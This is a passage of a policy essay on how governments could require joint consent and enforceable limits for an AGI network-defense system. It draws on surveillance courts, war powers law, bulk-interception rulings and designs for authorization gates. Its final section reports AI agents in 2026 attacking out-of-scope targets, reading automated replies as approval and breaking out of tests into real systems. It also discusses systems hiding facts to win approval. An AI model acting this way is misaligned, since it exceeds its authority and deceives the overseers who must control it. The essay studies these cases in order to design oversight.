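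Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, cited a similar figure as a success. In an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he said one person had planned about 2,000 targets in two weeks, when planning half as many would once have taken 50 to 100 people six months. If that person worked ten eight-hour days, each target got an average of 2.4 minutes. This is a vendor's claim about planning, and other people presumably reviewed the results. The closest older case is from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers had spent about 20 seconds on some AI-suggested targets, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military disputed that account and said its analysts check each target independently.

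Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", which is formally true. Lyngaas (2026) found in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for strikes but doesn't explicitly limit where AI may be used in choosing them. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional human rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She was concerned that the person pressing it often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the AI's recommendation.

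### Does a high approval rate prove a rubber stamp?

From 1979 through 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved almost 34,000 government applications and rejected 11. Most were for individual orders, which require probable cause for each target. Going by those numbers alone, the judges appear to have reviewed requests even less carefully than Claude Code's users do.

The numbers don't reflect what happens before a final decision. The government normally sends the court a draft, and the court's lawyers point out weaknesses. A judge may demand more evidence or signal that the application will fail as written. The government can then strengthen the request, narrow it or withdraw it, and a withdrawn draft didn't count as a rejection. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that 24.4 percent of the matters submitted over three months had been substantively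 changed.

Later statistics are more informative. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications and certifications. It granted 1,147 without changes, modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 completely. Only 1.6 percent were denied completely, but 29 percent were not granted as the government had proposed them. A strict, predictable approver could have an approval rate near 100 percent, because applicants would learn not to submit weak applications.

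Frequent changes don't prove that the review is good either. In 2016 and 2017, judges approved four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in them, including the omission of information that weakened the case against Page. The court usually hears only from the government, so even a judge who reads every page may have no way to discover what the government left out.

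A government could check whether approvers are paying attention by planting fake requests that they should refuse and measuring how many they catch. Airport security agencies already test X-ray screeners this way, by inserting false images of weapons into scans. In an AGI operation, the fake requests would look real but couldn't take effect, and the operation could take approvers off duty when their catch rate dropped.

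The court, which has 11 judges, also has a far smaller workload. At 300 referrals a day, the operation in the estimate would exceed the court's 2017 caseload in six days. The judges' careful back-and-forth is possible partly because they receive so few cases.

### When there is no time to ask

If intruders are copying tax files at 3:10 a.m., they take more records every minute that a response waits for approval. For such cases, a government can approve a response in advance, or let someone act first and seek ratification afterward.

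President Eisenhower used standing authorizations for nuclear weapons. In 1957 he authorized certain senior commanders to use them in specified circumstances if an attack left no time to reach him, and more detailed instructions followed in 1959. An enemy therefore couldn't prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting his communications. But commanders in the field had to judge whether the conditions were met. In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the government, later wrote that commanders in the Pacific often lost contact with Washington and that some had passed the authority to officers below them.

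It is therefore dangerous to grant emergency powers whenever an approver is unreachable, because that can happen every day. If the network-defense system may break into foreign servers whenever no approver answers, it has that power every night when the judge is asleep.

Automated air defenses are a narrower case of advance delegation. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* explains that they can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within parameters that people set beforehand. Advance delegation suits air defense because a missile seconds from impact leaves no time for debate and the range of responses is small. Even so, in 2003 American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet over Iraq, killing three airmen.

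Emergency surveillance uses ratification. The attorney general can authorize surveillance before a judge approves it if there is an emergency and the facts would support an ordinary order. The government has to tell a judge at the time and file a full application within seven days. If the judge refuses, or nobody applies, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally can't use what it learned unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

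The War Powers Resolution applies a similar idea to war, but it gives the president 60 days to get Congress's approval. The 60 days start when the president reports to Congress or, at the latest, 48 hours after forces enter hostilities. The forces can stay up to 30 more days if their safe withdrawal requires it.

| | Nuclear instructions | Emergency surveillance | War Powers Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
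| Who acts first? | Chosen senior commanders | Attorney general | President |
| Who must approve afterward? | Nobody | A judge | Congress |
| How soon? | No deadline | Seven days | 60 days, or 90 with the extension |
| What follows a refusal? | Not applicable | Surveillance stops and most results become unusable | Forces must leave, if the president accepts that the law applies |

The condition in the last cell has mattered a great deal. The Clinton administration bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 and argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by funding it. Some lawmakers sued, but the courts dismissed the case without enforcing the 60-day deadline. In 2011 the Obama administration continued operations in Libya past the deadline, arguing that they were too limited to count as "hostilities".

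The Iran war tested the limit again in 2026. Counted from the president's reporting deadline, the 60 days ended on May 1 and the longest possible extension ended on May 31. In late November, O'Connor described a continuing confrontation in which Iran was still striking American forces in the region. The time limit alone had not brought them home. By then the two countries had struck thousands of targets, and no vote against the war could undo those strikes. After 60 days, a president can also argue that withdrawal would endanger the troops, which makes Congress's choice harder than it was on the first day.

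### Keeping emergencies rare

Emergency routes tend to expand. When Congress created the emergency route for surveillance in 1978, the government had 24 hours to apply to the court. Congress extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. Use of these routes can also rise sharply. In March 2003, Attorney General John Ashcroft said he had authorized more than 170 emergency orders since September 11, over three times as many as all his predecessors had in the previous 23 years. Many of those orders may have been justified so soon after the attacks, and a judge still had to review them.

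That later review does much to keep the surveillance route tied to ordinary consent. The attorney general can act a few days early but can't gain a power that the court would refuse, and if the court does refuse, the government loses most of what it collected. An official who expects to lose in court therefore has little reason to act early. Under the War Powers Resolution, by contrast, a president who loses the vote forfeits nothing already gained, and the executive branch usually decides whether the clock is running.

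An emergency rule for the network-defense system should therefore stop the action automatically if nobody ratifies it by a deadline. Seven days would be far too long at an AGI system's speed. The deadline might be noon, with a duty judge available at any hour so that the emergency rule is never used just because an approver is asleep. The surveillance court already rotates its judges through duty in Washington.

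The rule should also cover only actions that can be reversed if consent is refused. If the system cuts off the tax agency's server at 3:10 and the judge says no at nine, an engineer can reconnect it. Wiping a foreign company's disk or reading private messages would have to wait for consent or be approved in advance under narrow conditions. Waiting will sometimes let the intruders escape with the files, and a government should admit this when it adopts the rule.

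An official or a system can also make a request urgent by holding it back until the last minute. The system's logs should show when it planned each action, and the mandate could deny the emergency route to any action planned more than a few hours earlier. The mandate could also require the legislature to review it if emergencies exceeded, say, one in 20 referred actions in a month. Exceeding that limit would mean either that the threat had changed or that people were using the emergency route to avoid asking for approval, and legislators would want to know in both cases.

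An emergency procedure has to be quick enough that officials can't use its slowness as an excuse for bypassing it. After the press revealed the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance in 2005, administration officials defended it partly by saying that the emergency procedure was too slow, because the attorney general had to be satisfied beforehand that the facts would support an order. Critics found that unconvincing, since Congress would probably have agreed to a faster procedure.

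### AI assistants for approvers

An AI assistant could help the approvers because it doesn't get tired. It could read all 3 million actions, group those that belong to one operation, and pick out the few that a person should review. It could also check facts that a hurried official would skip. After the Minab strike, some targeting experts suggested automatically comparing targets with public maps and sending anything odd to a person, according to The Decoder. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for errors and inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies.

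The results for Claude Code, including the 89 percent catch rate, are also encouraging. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. The comparison is suggestive at best, because another AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. When the outside testing company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, the classifier missed 12 percent at first. Improvements reduced that to 7 percent, but an adversary would keep looking for the attacks it still misses.

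An assistant is much less useful when the same system both proposes an action and advises on it. In the Iran war, Maven used Claude to rank targets and also to draft a legal justification for each strike, as Military Times reported in March. If an outdated record lists a school as a naval base, the ranking and the justification can repeat the same mistake, and the lawyer sees two documents that agree. An AGI system could also be disposed to win approval, either through bad training or because a leader built it that way. It could then describe its plan truthfully but leave out the one fact that would make a judge refuse, as the FBI's applications on Carter Page did.

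The approver's assistant should therefore come from a different supplier and answer to the approver, so that the agency running the operation can't adjust it. It should read the original records, not the acting system's summary, and make the best case for refusal. Officials could also record their own view before seeing any recommendation, since the radiologists did so badly when they saw a wrong suggestion first. These precautions would reduce shared errors but not eliminate them, because two models from rival companies may have been trained on much of the same text. Neither model could have found the analyst's note about the school without access to the tool that held it.

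An assistant meant to help the approver can also end up replacing them. Claude Code's new default has the classifier approve safe actions and block risky ones, and it asks the user only in some cases. That may be better for a programmer than 50 unread prompts, but for a state it means that a person consents to the classifier's rules and the cases it refers, while software applies the mandate to everything else. It would be false to call the day's other 2,999,700 actions "human-approved", and a legislature that believed it would have little reason to ask who wrote the rules.

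## How far into execution must joint consent reach?

People can't approve each of the system's 3 million daily actions, so joint consent has to stop somewhere between the goal and the individual command. Suppose it stops at the goal. The head of government and the legislative committee both sign the network-defense mandate, and the head of government then directs the system alone for six months, picking the plan, approving the operations and hearing first what the system has found. It is doubtful whether the committee still controls anything.

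### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. The paper's examples include top executives who approve whatever their divisions propose, and presidents who have real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

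In their model, a subordinate proposes a project to a superior who can always overrule him. Each of them tries to find out what the possible projects would lead to, and each may fail. If the superior succeeds, she chooses the project she likes best. If she fails, she approves his proposal, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. Her expected gain is:

u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

| Symbol | Meaning |
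|---|---|
| u | The superior's expected gain |
| E | The chance that she finds out for herself |
| e | The chance that the subordinate finds out |
| B | What her favorite project is worth to her |
| α | The share of B that she can expect from his favorite project, which is higher when their aims agree |
| g(E) | The cost of her own investigation |

The subordinate's choice goes through with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the chance that the superior learns for itself what a proposal would do and e is the chance that the subordinate learns this. Someone directing an AGI system could nearly always learn what a proposal would do, so e would be close to 1. If the committee can work out for itself the consequences of one proposal in ten, the director's choice prevails about nine times in ten, even if the committee signs every proposal.

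Adding a second approver can even make it less likely that anyone understands a proposal, if each relies on the other to check. For example, if a sole approver would have a 20 percent chance of understanding it, but two would each have an independent 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one understands it falls from 20 percent to 19 percent. Aghion and Tirole find that superiors who share the same aims do investigate less for this reason, and that the subordinate can gain control as a result. The exception is when the effort of investigating rises so steeply that several light investigations work better than one thorough one. Superiors with conflicting aims may have more reason to investigate for themselves, which favors choosing approvers from rival institutions, though they may also have more reason to veto.

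In the model, a subordinate helps his superior investigate only if the share of his own benefit that he would keep when she decides is greater than e. When e is close to 1, he almost never helps unless the two want nearly the same things. A director who learns almost everything from an AGI system therefore has little reason to brief the committee, so the mandate has to make reporting compulsory.

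Two of the model's assumptions fit government use of AI badly. First, the model assumes that the subordinate's favorite project never harms the superior, so the superior can sensibly approve proposals she doesn't understand. If a leader might use the system against political opponents, an approver who doesn't understand a proposal should refuse it. Second, the model assumes that the main drawback of supervision is that subordinates work less hard when they expect their boss to overrule them. An AI system needn't reduce its effort for this reason, so supervising it may have smaller drawbacks than supervising people.

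If a mandate requires joint consent only once, the two institutions share control over the goal but not the work. To share control over the work, the committee would have to learn about it from someone other than the director, early enough to change it.

### Agree on the goal and check afterward

A legislature that leaves the means to officials can still check on their work. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways to do this, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". On a police patrol, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. With a fire alarm, they set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies for them.

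Fire-alarm oversight takes little of legislators' time, because they act only where someone has complained. The people an agency harms are often the first to notice, and an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave well even before anyone makes one. A committee that rarely intervenes may therefore still have some control over the agency.

Audits can also find problems that nobody would have brought to an approver, such as lost equipment. In October 2026, Britain's surveillance watchdog disclosed that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, couldn't account for thousands of USB sticks, hard drives and other storage devices (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). Audits can also reveal the combined effect of many small actions, such as the six in the housing-benefits example.

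But fire-alarm oversight depends on someone knowing about the harm. The company in the neutral country would find a dead server and might never learn who had attacked it. Officials can also try to keep harm from being reported instead of preventing it. A chapter on criminal justice in *Accountability Reconsidered* (2023) argues that being watched can lead politicians to reduce the chance of bad news even at voters' expense. A ministry whose AGI system drafts its own reports could do the same with less effort. Audits can also be slow. The watchdog said the problems behind GCHQ's missing devices had first come up several years earlier.

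Scholars have disagreed for decades about how much control delegation leaves with the legislature. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes two camps. One expects officials to use their expertise to mislead legislators, and so regards delegation as abdication, while the other trusts oversight to prevent this. An AGI operation would widen the gap in expertise, which supports the pessimists' case. But it could also keep much fuller records than a human ministry, which would help auditors.

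### Ask before each grave action

A judge who reviews one proposed break-in has a specific question to answer and evidence to weigh, and doesn't need to trust the director or understand the whole six-month plan. If the rule works, no grave action goes ahead just because one person wanted it. A government could define "grave" narrowly to keep the number of requests small enough for judges to read.

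The weakness is that the judge sees the operation in pieces. Twelve break-ins in twelve countries might each be reasonable but together amount to a campaign that the legislature would have refused to start.

Earlier decisions also limit what the judge can choose. Suppose the plan relied on tracing attacks and never encrypted the tax files. When intruders start copying the files, the judge can only approve the break-in or let the thieves keep readable copies. The planner had already ruled out encryption, the better option, and so holds much of the real authority even though the judge has the final word.

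### Ask at the goal, the plan and fixed points

If the approvers also have to consent to the plan, they can study it when nobody is in a hurry. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only once the document is finished usually have to accept it. A committee that reviewed the network-defense plan in January could rule out break-ins abroad or require the tax agency to encrypt its files.

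The mandate would then set further points at which work must stop for consent, such as the first action against a foreign machine, the addition of another agency's network, or the arrival of a new model. Because these points are fixed in advance, the director can't choose a convenient time to ask.

This arrangement takes the most preparation. An AGI system could revise its plan every hour, and by the second week the approved version might describe very little of what the system was doing. Fixed points also cover only events that the drafters foresaw, so the arrangement needs general tests for when the system must return for consent to something unforeseen.

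### What the European Court required

Bulk interception is a useful comparison because a single approval covers a huge number of later steps, and the people affected seldom find out. An agency taps the cables and other links that carry international communications, filters the traffic with search terms called "selectors", and lets analysts read some of the results. A "strong" selector, such as an email address, is tied to a particular person. European governments use bulk interception partly to detect cyberattacks early, which is also the purpose of the network-defense system.

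The leading ruling is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), which concerned rules Britain has since replaced. The Court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning officials must assess at every stage whether the measure is necessary and proportionate.

| Stage | What the Court required |
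|---|---|
| Setting the purpose and scope | Approval beforehand from a body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court |
| Choosing which links to tap | The approving body must know which routes the agency is likely to intercept |
| Choosing search terms | The approval must at least identify the types or categories |
| Using a term tied to an identifiable person | Recorded reasons and prior approval inside the agency, with a separate and objective check |
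| Every stage, including storage, sharing and deletion | Supervision by an independent authority, supported by detailed records |
| Afterward | Independent review, and an effective remedy for people who suspect interception |

The old British rules had several faults. A minister alone issued the warrants, and the applications didn't have to identify even the categories of search terms. Analysts could add a particular person's email address as a search term without a colleague's prior approval, as long as they recorded a reason, partly by choosing text from a drop-down menu. The minister's certificates used phrases as general as "material providing intelligence on terrorism" to describe what analysts could read. According to Voorhoof (2021), the Court in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* found violations of both the right to privacy and journalists' right to protect their sources.

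The case illustrates Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. The minister had formal authority over interception, but the agency chose the links and search terms that determined which messages an analyst could read.

The Court required an outside body to approve the categories of search terms, but left approval of the terms tied to individuals to the agency's own staff. The British and Dutch governments had argued that having to justify search terms in the authorization would seriously reduce the value of bulk interception, and the Court accepted that listing them all might not be feasible. This compromise protects people from a careless or prying analyst. It does much less to protect them from the agency's leader, because the analyst and the official who approves the terms both answer to that leader.

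The Court also accepted that a state may intercept communications on fairly broad grounds if its other safeguards are strong enough to compensate. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted a broad AGI mandate would have to let joint consent reach further into execution.

Separate opinions criticized the European Court of Human Rights' approach. One, in the Court's earlier judgment of 2018, argued that even good review after the fact couldn't make up for leaving both authorization and implementation entirely to the executive. That argument is a direct objection to seeking consent only for the goal, and it was made even though Britain's review had been substantial. In 2016, according to the Court, inspectors examined 970 interception warrants, equal to 32 percent of the new ones issued that year.

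Another separate opinion, published with the European Court of Human Rights' 2021 judgment, criticized the unclear legal nature of the end-to-end safeguards. The criticism is fair, because the Court judges each regime as a whole, so a government can't be sure which missing safeguard would lead the Court to find a violation.

### Britain's double lock

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires two approvals for a bulk interception warrant. A minister issues the warrant, but it takes effect only if a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, approves the decision. The warrant must list the operational purposes for which the agency may select messages to examine. It lasts six months, and renewing it requires both approvals again.

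Joint consent is also needed at some points during execution. The minister and the judge must normally both approve adding an operational purpose. They must also normally approve a separate warrant before the content of messages can be selected because the messages belong to someone known to be in the British Islands. The Act therefore comes closest to requiring joint consent to the goal, to the plan and at fixed points during execution.

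The judicial commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions by the standards of judicial review and doesn't decide the matter afresh. If the commissioner refuses approval, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who heads the oversight body, to decide.

The oversight body is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), whose duties have grown to include further approvals during execution. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists prior approval for searches of bulk material that aim to identify confidential journalistic material or sources. For long undercover deployments, IPCO inspects the operation and writes a report before a judge approves the renewal. This may be the most useful precedent for an AGI operation because the judge gets an account of the work from someone who isn't running it.

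Judges refused "few applications" for the more intrusive powers in 2023, as in earlier years, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*, which credits careful applicants and rigorous judges. In 2025, authorities submitted 349,097 applications for communications data, such as records of who contacted whom, and IPCO authorized 316,961, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). The difference is about 9 percent, but it may include applications that the authorities withdrew or corrected. Communications data applications are also separate from the warrants that need approval from a minister and a judge. As with the American surveillance court, we can't tell from the number of refusals how carefully anyone read the requests.

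The government still defends the double lock, which is a better sign that it is workable. In *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, delivered in November 2026, Jarvis (2026) called independent oversight integral to the Act. A minister speaking as IPCO's guest was unlikely to criticise oversight, but ten years is long enough for an unworkable rule to have become a public grievance.

The weak point is the information that overseers receive. In 2023 the foreign secretary denied the commissioner access to some documents, the first time any public authority had done so, and released them only in September 2024. In a separate case, MI5 gave courts a false account about an informant known as Agent X. The closed version of the commissioner's report on that case went to the prime minister, the High Court and others in July 2026, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes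 report into Agent X Investigation*.

Money is another constraint. IPCO's budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4 percent while demand rose, and the office warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior no longer controls the decision, despite still having the right to make it.

### When to ask again

Neither the Court nor the Act provides a general rule for a step that nobody foresaw. The arguments so far suggest four tests, none of which any government is known to have adopted as a set. An action would need fresh joint consent if it

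- cannot be undone,
- uses means that are absent from the approved plan,
- changes who holds power, or
- depends on a disputed reading of the mandate.

Irreversible actions matter because they leave the superior without formal authority, which in Aghion and Tirole's model is the right to reverse a subordinate's decision. A superior can't reverse the decision once the system has wiped a disk or read a private message. Strictly speaking, no action can be fully undone, since even a four-hour cutoff means four hours of lost work. The mandate therefore needs a threshold for what counts as irreversible, such as serious harm that engineers couldn't repair within a day. While the system waits for an answer to its request for consent, it can still take reversible steps under the emergency rule, such as disconnecting the tax agency's server.

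The test about means exists because approvers consent only to what they have read. If the plan covers tracing attacks and the system now proposes to impersonate a foreign police officer, nobody has agreed to the impersonation. The British rule on adding operational purposes works similarly. How often the system must return to the approvers depends on how specifically the plan describes means. It would return constantly under a plan that lists exact commands and almost never under one that allows "technical measures". The Court's categories of search terms suggest a sensible level of detail in between.

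Some actions affect whether an approver will be able to refuse next time. The system might take over the committee's email, move a court's records into the agency that the court supervises, or write the rules for appointing inspectors. Each step could be formally reversible and consistent with the plan, yet leave nobody able to reverse it. The director's and the committee's interests also differ most over such actions, so approving a proposal on trust is most dangerous here. Because almost everything a government does shifts some power, the test needs a short list of actions, perhaps those that affect the approvers, the courts, elections, the press or the system's own permissions.

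Finally, two institutions can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. If the committee thinks "defend" excludes attacks on foreign servers and the head of government thinks it includes them, they never agreed on that point. Acting on the head of government's reading would mean acting with only one party's consent. A clear-statement rule settles some of these cases in advance. For the rest, a written objection from either approver should be enough to establish a dispute.

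Wiping the disk in the neutral country meets at least the first test. It also meets the second unless the plan specifically described such attacks, and the fourth if anyone objects to calling it defense. Cutting off a clerk's infected laptop meets none of them, so it can go ahead under the standing authorization. The tests should apply to an operation as a whole, or the system could divide a serious action into many steps that are each harmless.

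If the director alone decides whether an action meets the test for joint consent, the committee can use its right to consent only when the director chooses to ask. The system could flag actions likely to meet the test, but each approver should also be able to see the list of planned operations and bring any of them to the committee for consent.

### One to stop, several to proceed

An operation under joint consent should continue only while every required approver still agrees to it. If one of two approvers withdraws, the operation has only the other's consent. If stopping it required both to agree, the director could continue with the support of just one, and joint consent would be needed only at signing. Aghion and Tirole make the related point that requiring superiors to agree unanimously before they intervene gives the subordinate more real authority.

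Joint consent leads to more needless stops. Suppose two approvers judge independently, and each notices 30 percent of harmful operations and wrongly objects to 5 percent of good ones.

| Rule for stopping | Harmful operations stopped | Good operations stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either approver can stop | 51 percent | About 10 percent |
| Both must agree to stop | 9 percent | 0.25 percent |

If one operation in 100 is harmful, letting either approver stop an operation is worthwhile only when a harmful operation does more than about 22 times as much harm as a needless stop. A break-in that could lead another country to retaliate might well meet that condition if a needless stop means only a day's delay, but cutting off infected laptops probably wouldn't. Letting one approver stop an operation is therefore best suited to actions that meet one of the four tests.

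A hostile veto could do much more harm than a day's delay. An approver might refuse in order to win something unrelated, as both sides did when Section 702 lapsed, or because a foreign government was blackmailing them. Meanwhile the intruders keep working, and the head of government has to give in or accept more damage.

If each of two approvers has an independent 2 percent chance of being under someone else's control, an outsider has about a 4 percent chance of being able to block a legitimate defense. The chance that both are compromised and could approve an abuse is only 0.04 percent. Requiring both to consent therefore protects much better against misuse than against sabotage, and a country under constant attack might reasonably want a different balance.

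The mandate can reduce the damage from a hostile veto without abolishing the veto. Stopping an operation should put the system into a safe state that both institutions agreed on beforehand. In the running example, existing blocks and cutoffs would stay in place, and the system would start nothing new outside the government's network. The right to stop an operation should not include a right to order a different one, because that would give one approver control of the system. The mandate could also require the objector to give written reasons within a day.

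Someone must then settle the dispute. In Britain, a minister can take a judge's refusal to a more senior judge. An AGI mandate could name a small panel that is chosen before any dispute and that the director cannot dismiss. For reversible actions, an objection could lapse after three days unless the panel upheld it. For irreversible ones, it should stand until the panel overruled it or the objector withdrew it, since the director could otherwise win by waiting for it to lapse.

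### The break-in under all three answers

At 3:10 a.m., the system proposes to enter the rented server in the neutral country and wipe its disk. In each version, the head of government and the committee have jointly approved the goal.

If joint consent to the goal is enough, the head of government can approve the operation alone and the disk will be erased a minute later. The committee may learn of it from the next audit or from the neutral country's ambassador. If a clinic stored its records on the same disk, the committee can hold a hearing and cut the program's budget, but it can't restore the records.

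If every grave action needs consent, the system disconnects the tax agency's server and wakes the duty judge. The judge examines the evidence that the intruders control the foreign server, and may ask who else uses it. But the judge doesn't know that this is the ninth such break-in this month, and the committee hasn't heard about any of them.

Under the third arrangement, the committee and the head of government approved the plan in January after the judge reviewed its legality. They allowed tracing abroad but made entry into any foreign machine a fixed point. The system disconnects the tax agency's server, then asks the head of government and the judge for consent and notifies the committee's duty member, who can stop the break-in. All three know the plan, and the request describes the eight earlier break-ins.

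| Approver | | Consent to the goal | Consent to each grave action | Consent to goal, plan and fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Sees | Whatever the system reports | Whatever the system reports | Whatever the system reports |
| | Can stop | Any action | Any action | Any action |
| | Is responsible for | Every choice after the goal | The plan, and the break-in jointly | The plan and the break-in, both jointly |
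| Committee | Sees | The mandate and later audits | The mandate and later audits | The mandate, the plan and notice of the break-in |
| | Can stop | Future work, by cutting money | Future work, by cutting money | The plan, and this break-in |
| | Is responsible for | The choice of goal | The choice of goal | The plan, and letting the break-in proceed |
| Judge | Sees | Nothing, unless somebody sues | The evidence for this break-in | The evidence and the plan behind it |
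| | Can stop | Nothing, unless somebody sues | This break-in | This break-in, and unlawful parts of the plan |
| | Is responsible for | Any later ruling | The legality of this break-in | The legality of the plan and of this break-in |

The clear advantage of limiting joint consent to the goal is that everyone knows whom to blame. When three people share a decision, each can claim to have relied on the others. Recording which question each approver answered would make that claim harder, because the judge would be responsible for the evidence and the committee for accepting the risk of retaliation.

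The committee has to do the most under the third arrangement, but much of the benefit comes before any emergency. If a member asks in January why the tax files aren't encrypted and makes encryption a condition of the plan, the intruders may end up copying files they can't read, and there may be no need to wipe anyone's disk.

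## What makes the limits hold while the system is running?

In January the committee decided that the network-defense system may not enter a foreign machine without fresh consent. A written decision can't by itself stop a command sent to the neutral country's server at 3:10 a.m. The government can put the rule in the system's instructions and trust the system to comply, or it can build a mechanism that blocks the command until the right people have agreed.

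### Do current systems stay within their limits?

Instructions alone don't reliably make the limits hold, judging by tests in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The model completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, two earlier OpenAI models. Even after AISI reworded the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems, Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets that weren't on the list.

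Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A system like this might treat a judge's out-of-office message as consent. Asking for consent is therefore a weak safeguard unless something other than the system decides whether a reply counts as approval.

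These percentages don't show how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. The public version has its filters on, and AISI warned that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. The figures also count completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from greater skill, although AISI found that Astra also took unsanctioned steps more often.

Some systems have exceeded their limits outside simulations. Help Net Security lists a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that had broken out of an OpenAI security test. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations after someone mistakenly configured a test environment with internet access. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal and read files that weren't public.

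OpenAI then suspended the launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. It did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026), *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. A pre-release version solved AISI's hardest cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That test measures skill, and it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its scope more reliably.

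### A gate outside the model

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how to control what AI agents do and concludes that separate software should check every action when the agent attempts it. Training a model to respect limits is a useful first filter because it reduces the number of bad requests. But it makes compliance only probable, and it leaves no record that anyone checked a rule.

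This separate software is called the gate. The system starts with no power over the network, and the gate grants it access by issuing credentials, which are digital passes that other computers check before they obey a command. A credential can cover one task and then expire. For tonight's intrusion, the gate might issue one that lets the system read the tax agency's traffic logs for an hour.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would give agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. In high-stakes areas such as critical infrastructure, agents would get permission only when they needed it and only for as long as the immediate task lasted, with a person's approval where appropriate. A mandate can set out the same mixture of standing authorization and per-action consent on paper.

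An AGI system would probably divide its work among many copies of itself, so its passes have to narrow as they move from one copy to the next. A copy that is allowed to read logs and disconnect machines could give a second copy the power to read logs, but not the power to delete them. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) also describes a limit on how many times agents can pass authority on. If the limit is zero, the first copy to receive a pass must do the work itself.

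Budgets need to cover all the copies together. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that may buy one item and hands the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Both helpers obey their limits, but the agent ends up with two items. The remedy is a shared counter that checks the remaining budget and reserves part of it in a single step, so that two helpers can't both claim the last item. The mandate's cap of 200 disconnected machines would need such a counter.

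Retries can also exceed a budget. If a command times out, it may have worked anyway, and a second attempt could double the effect. Banks and online shops handle this by giving both attempts the same reference number. Zhou and Zhang point out that an AI agent may respond to a timeout by trying a different tool or splitting the job in two, so the second attempt no longer looks like a repeat.

For joint consent, the gate would issue a pass only after enough members of a named group, such as two out of three, had signed. Ibrahim and Li include this in their list of delegation types, but their software doesn't count the signatures, so a trusted outside check has to confirm them first. A signature shows that someone used the judge's key, but as Surapani and colleagues note, it can't show that the judge understood what the action would do.

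When an approver withdraws consent, every pass that came from it should stop working. In Ibrahim and Li's design, the gate traces each request back through the chain of agents to a person, so breaking one link blocks everything below it. Zhou and Zhang describe another system, which lets an agent shared by several others keep its access as long as one independent line of authorization remains. That makes sense in an office where two managers use the same assistant, but under joint consent it would be a serious mistake, because if the judge withdrew, the head of government's approval alone would keep the break-in going.

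Finally, the gate needs a log that the operator can't quietly edit. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an old entry invalidates all the later fingerprints. But an operator who holds the only copy could recalculate them all, so the committee and the court should each receive a copy of every entry as the gate makes the decision.

### One request from start to finish

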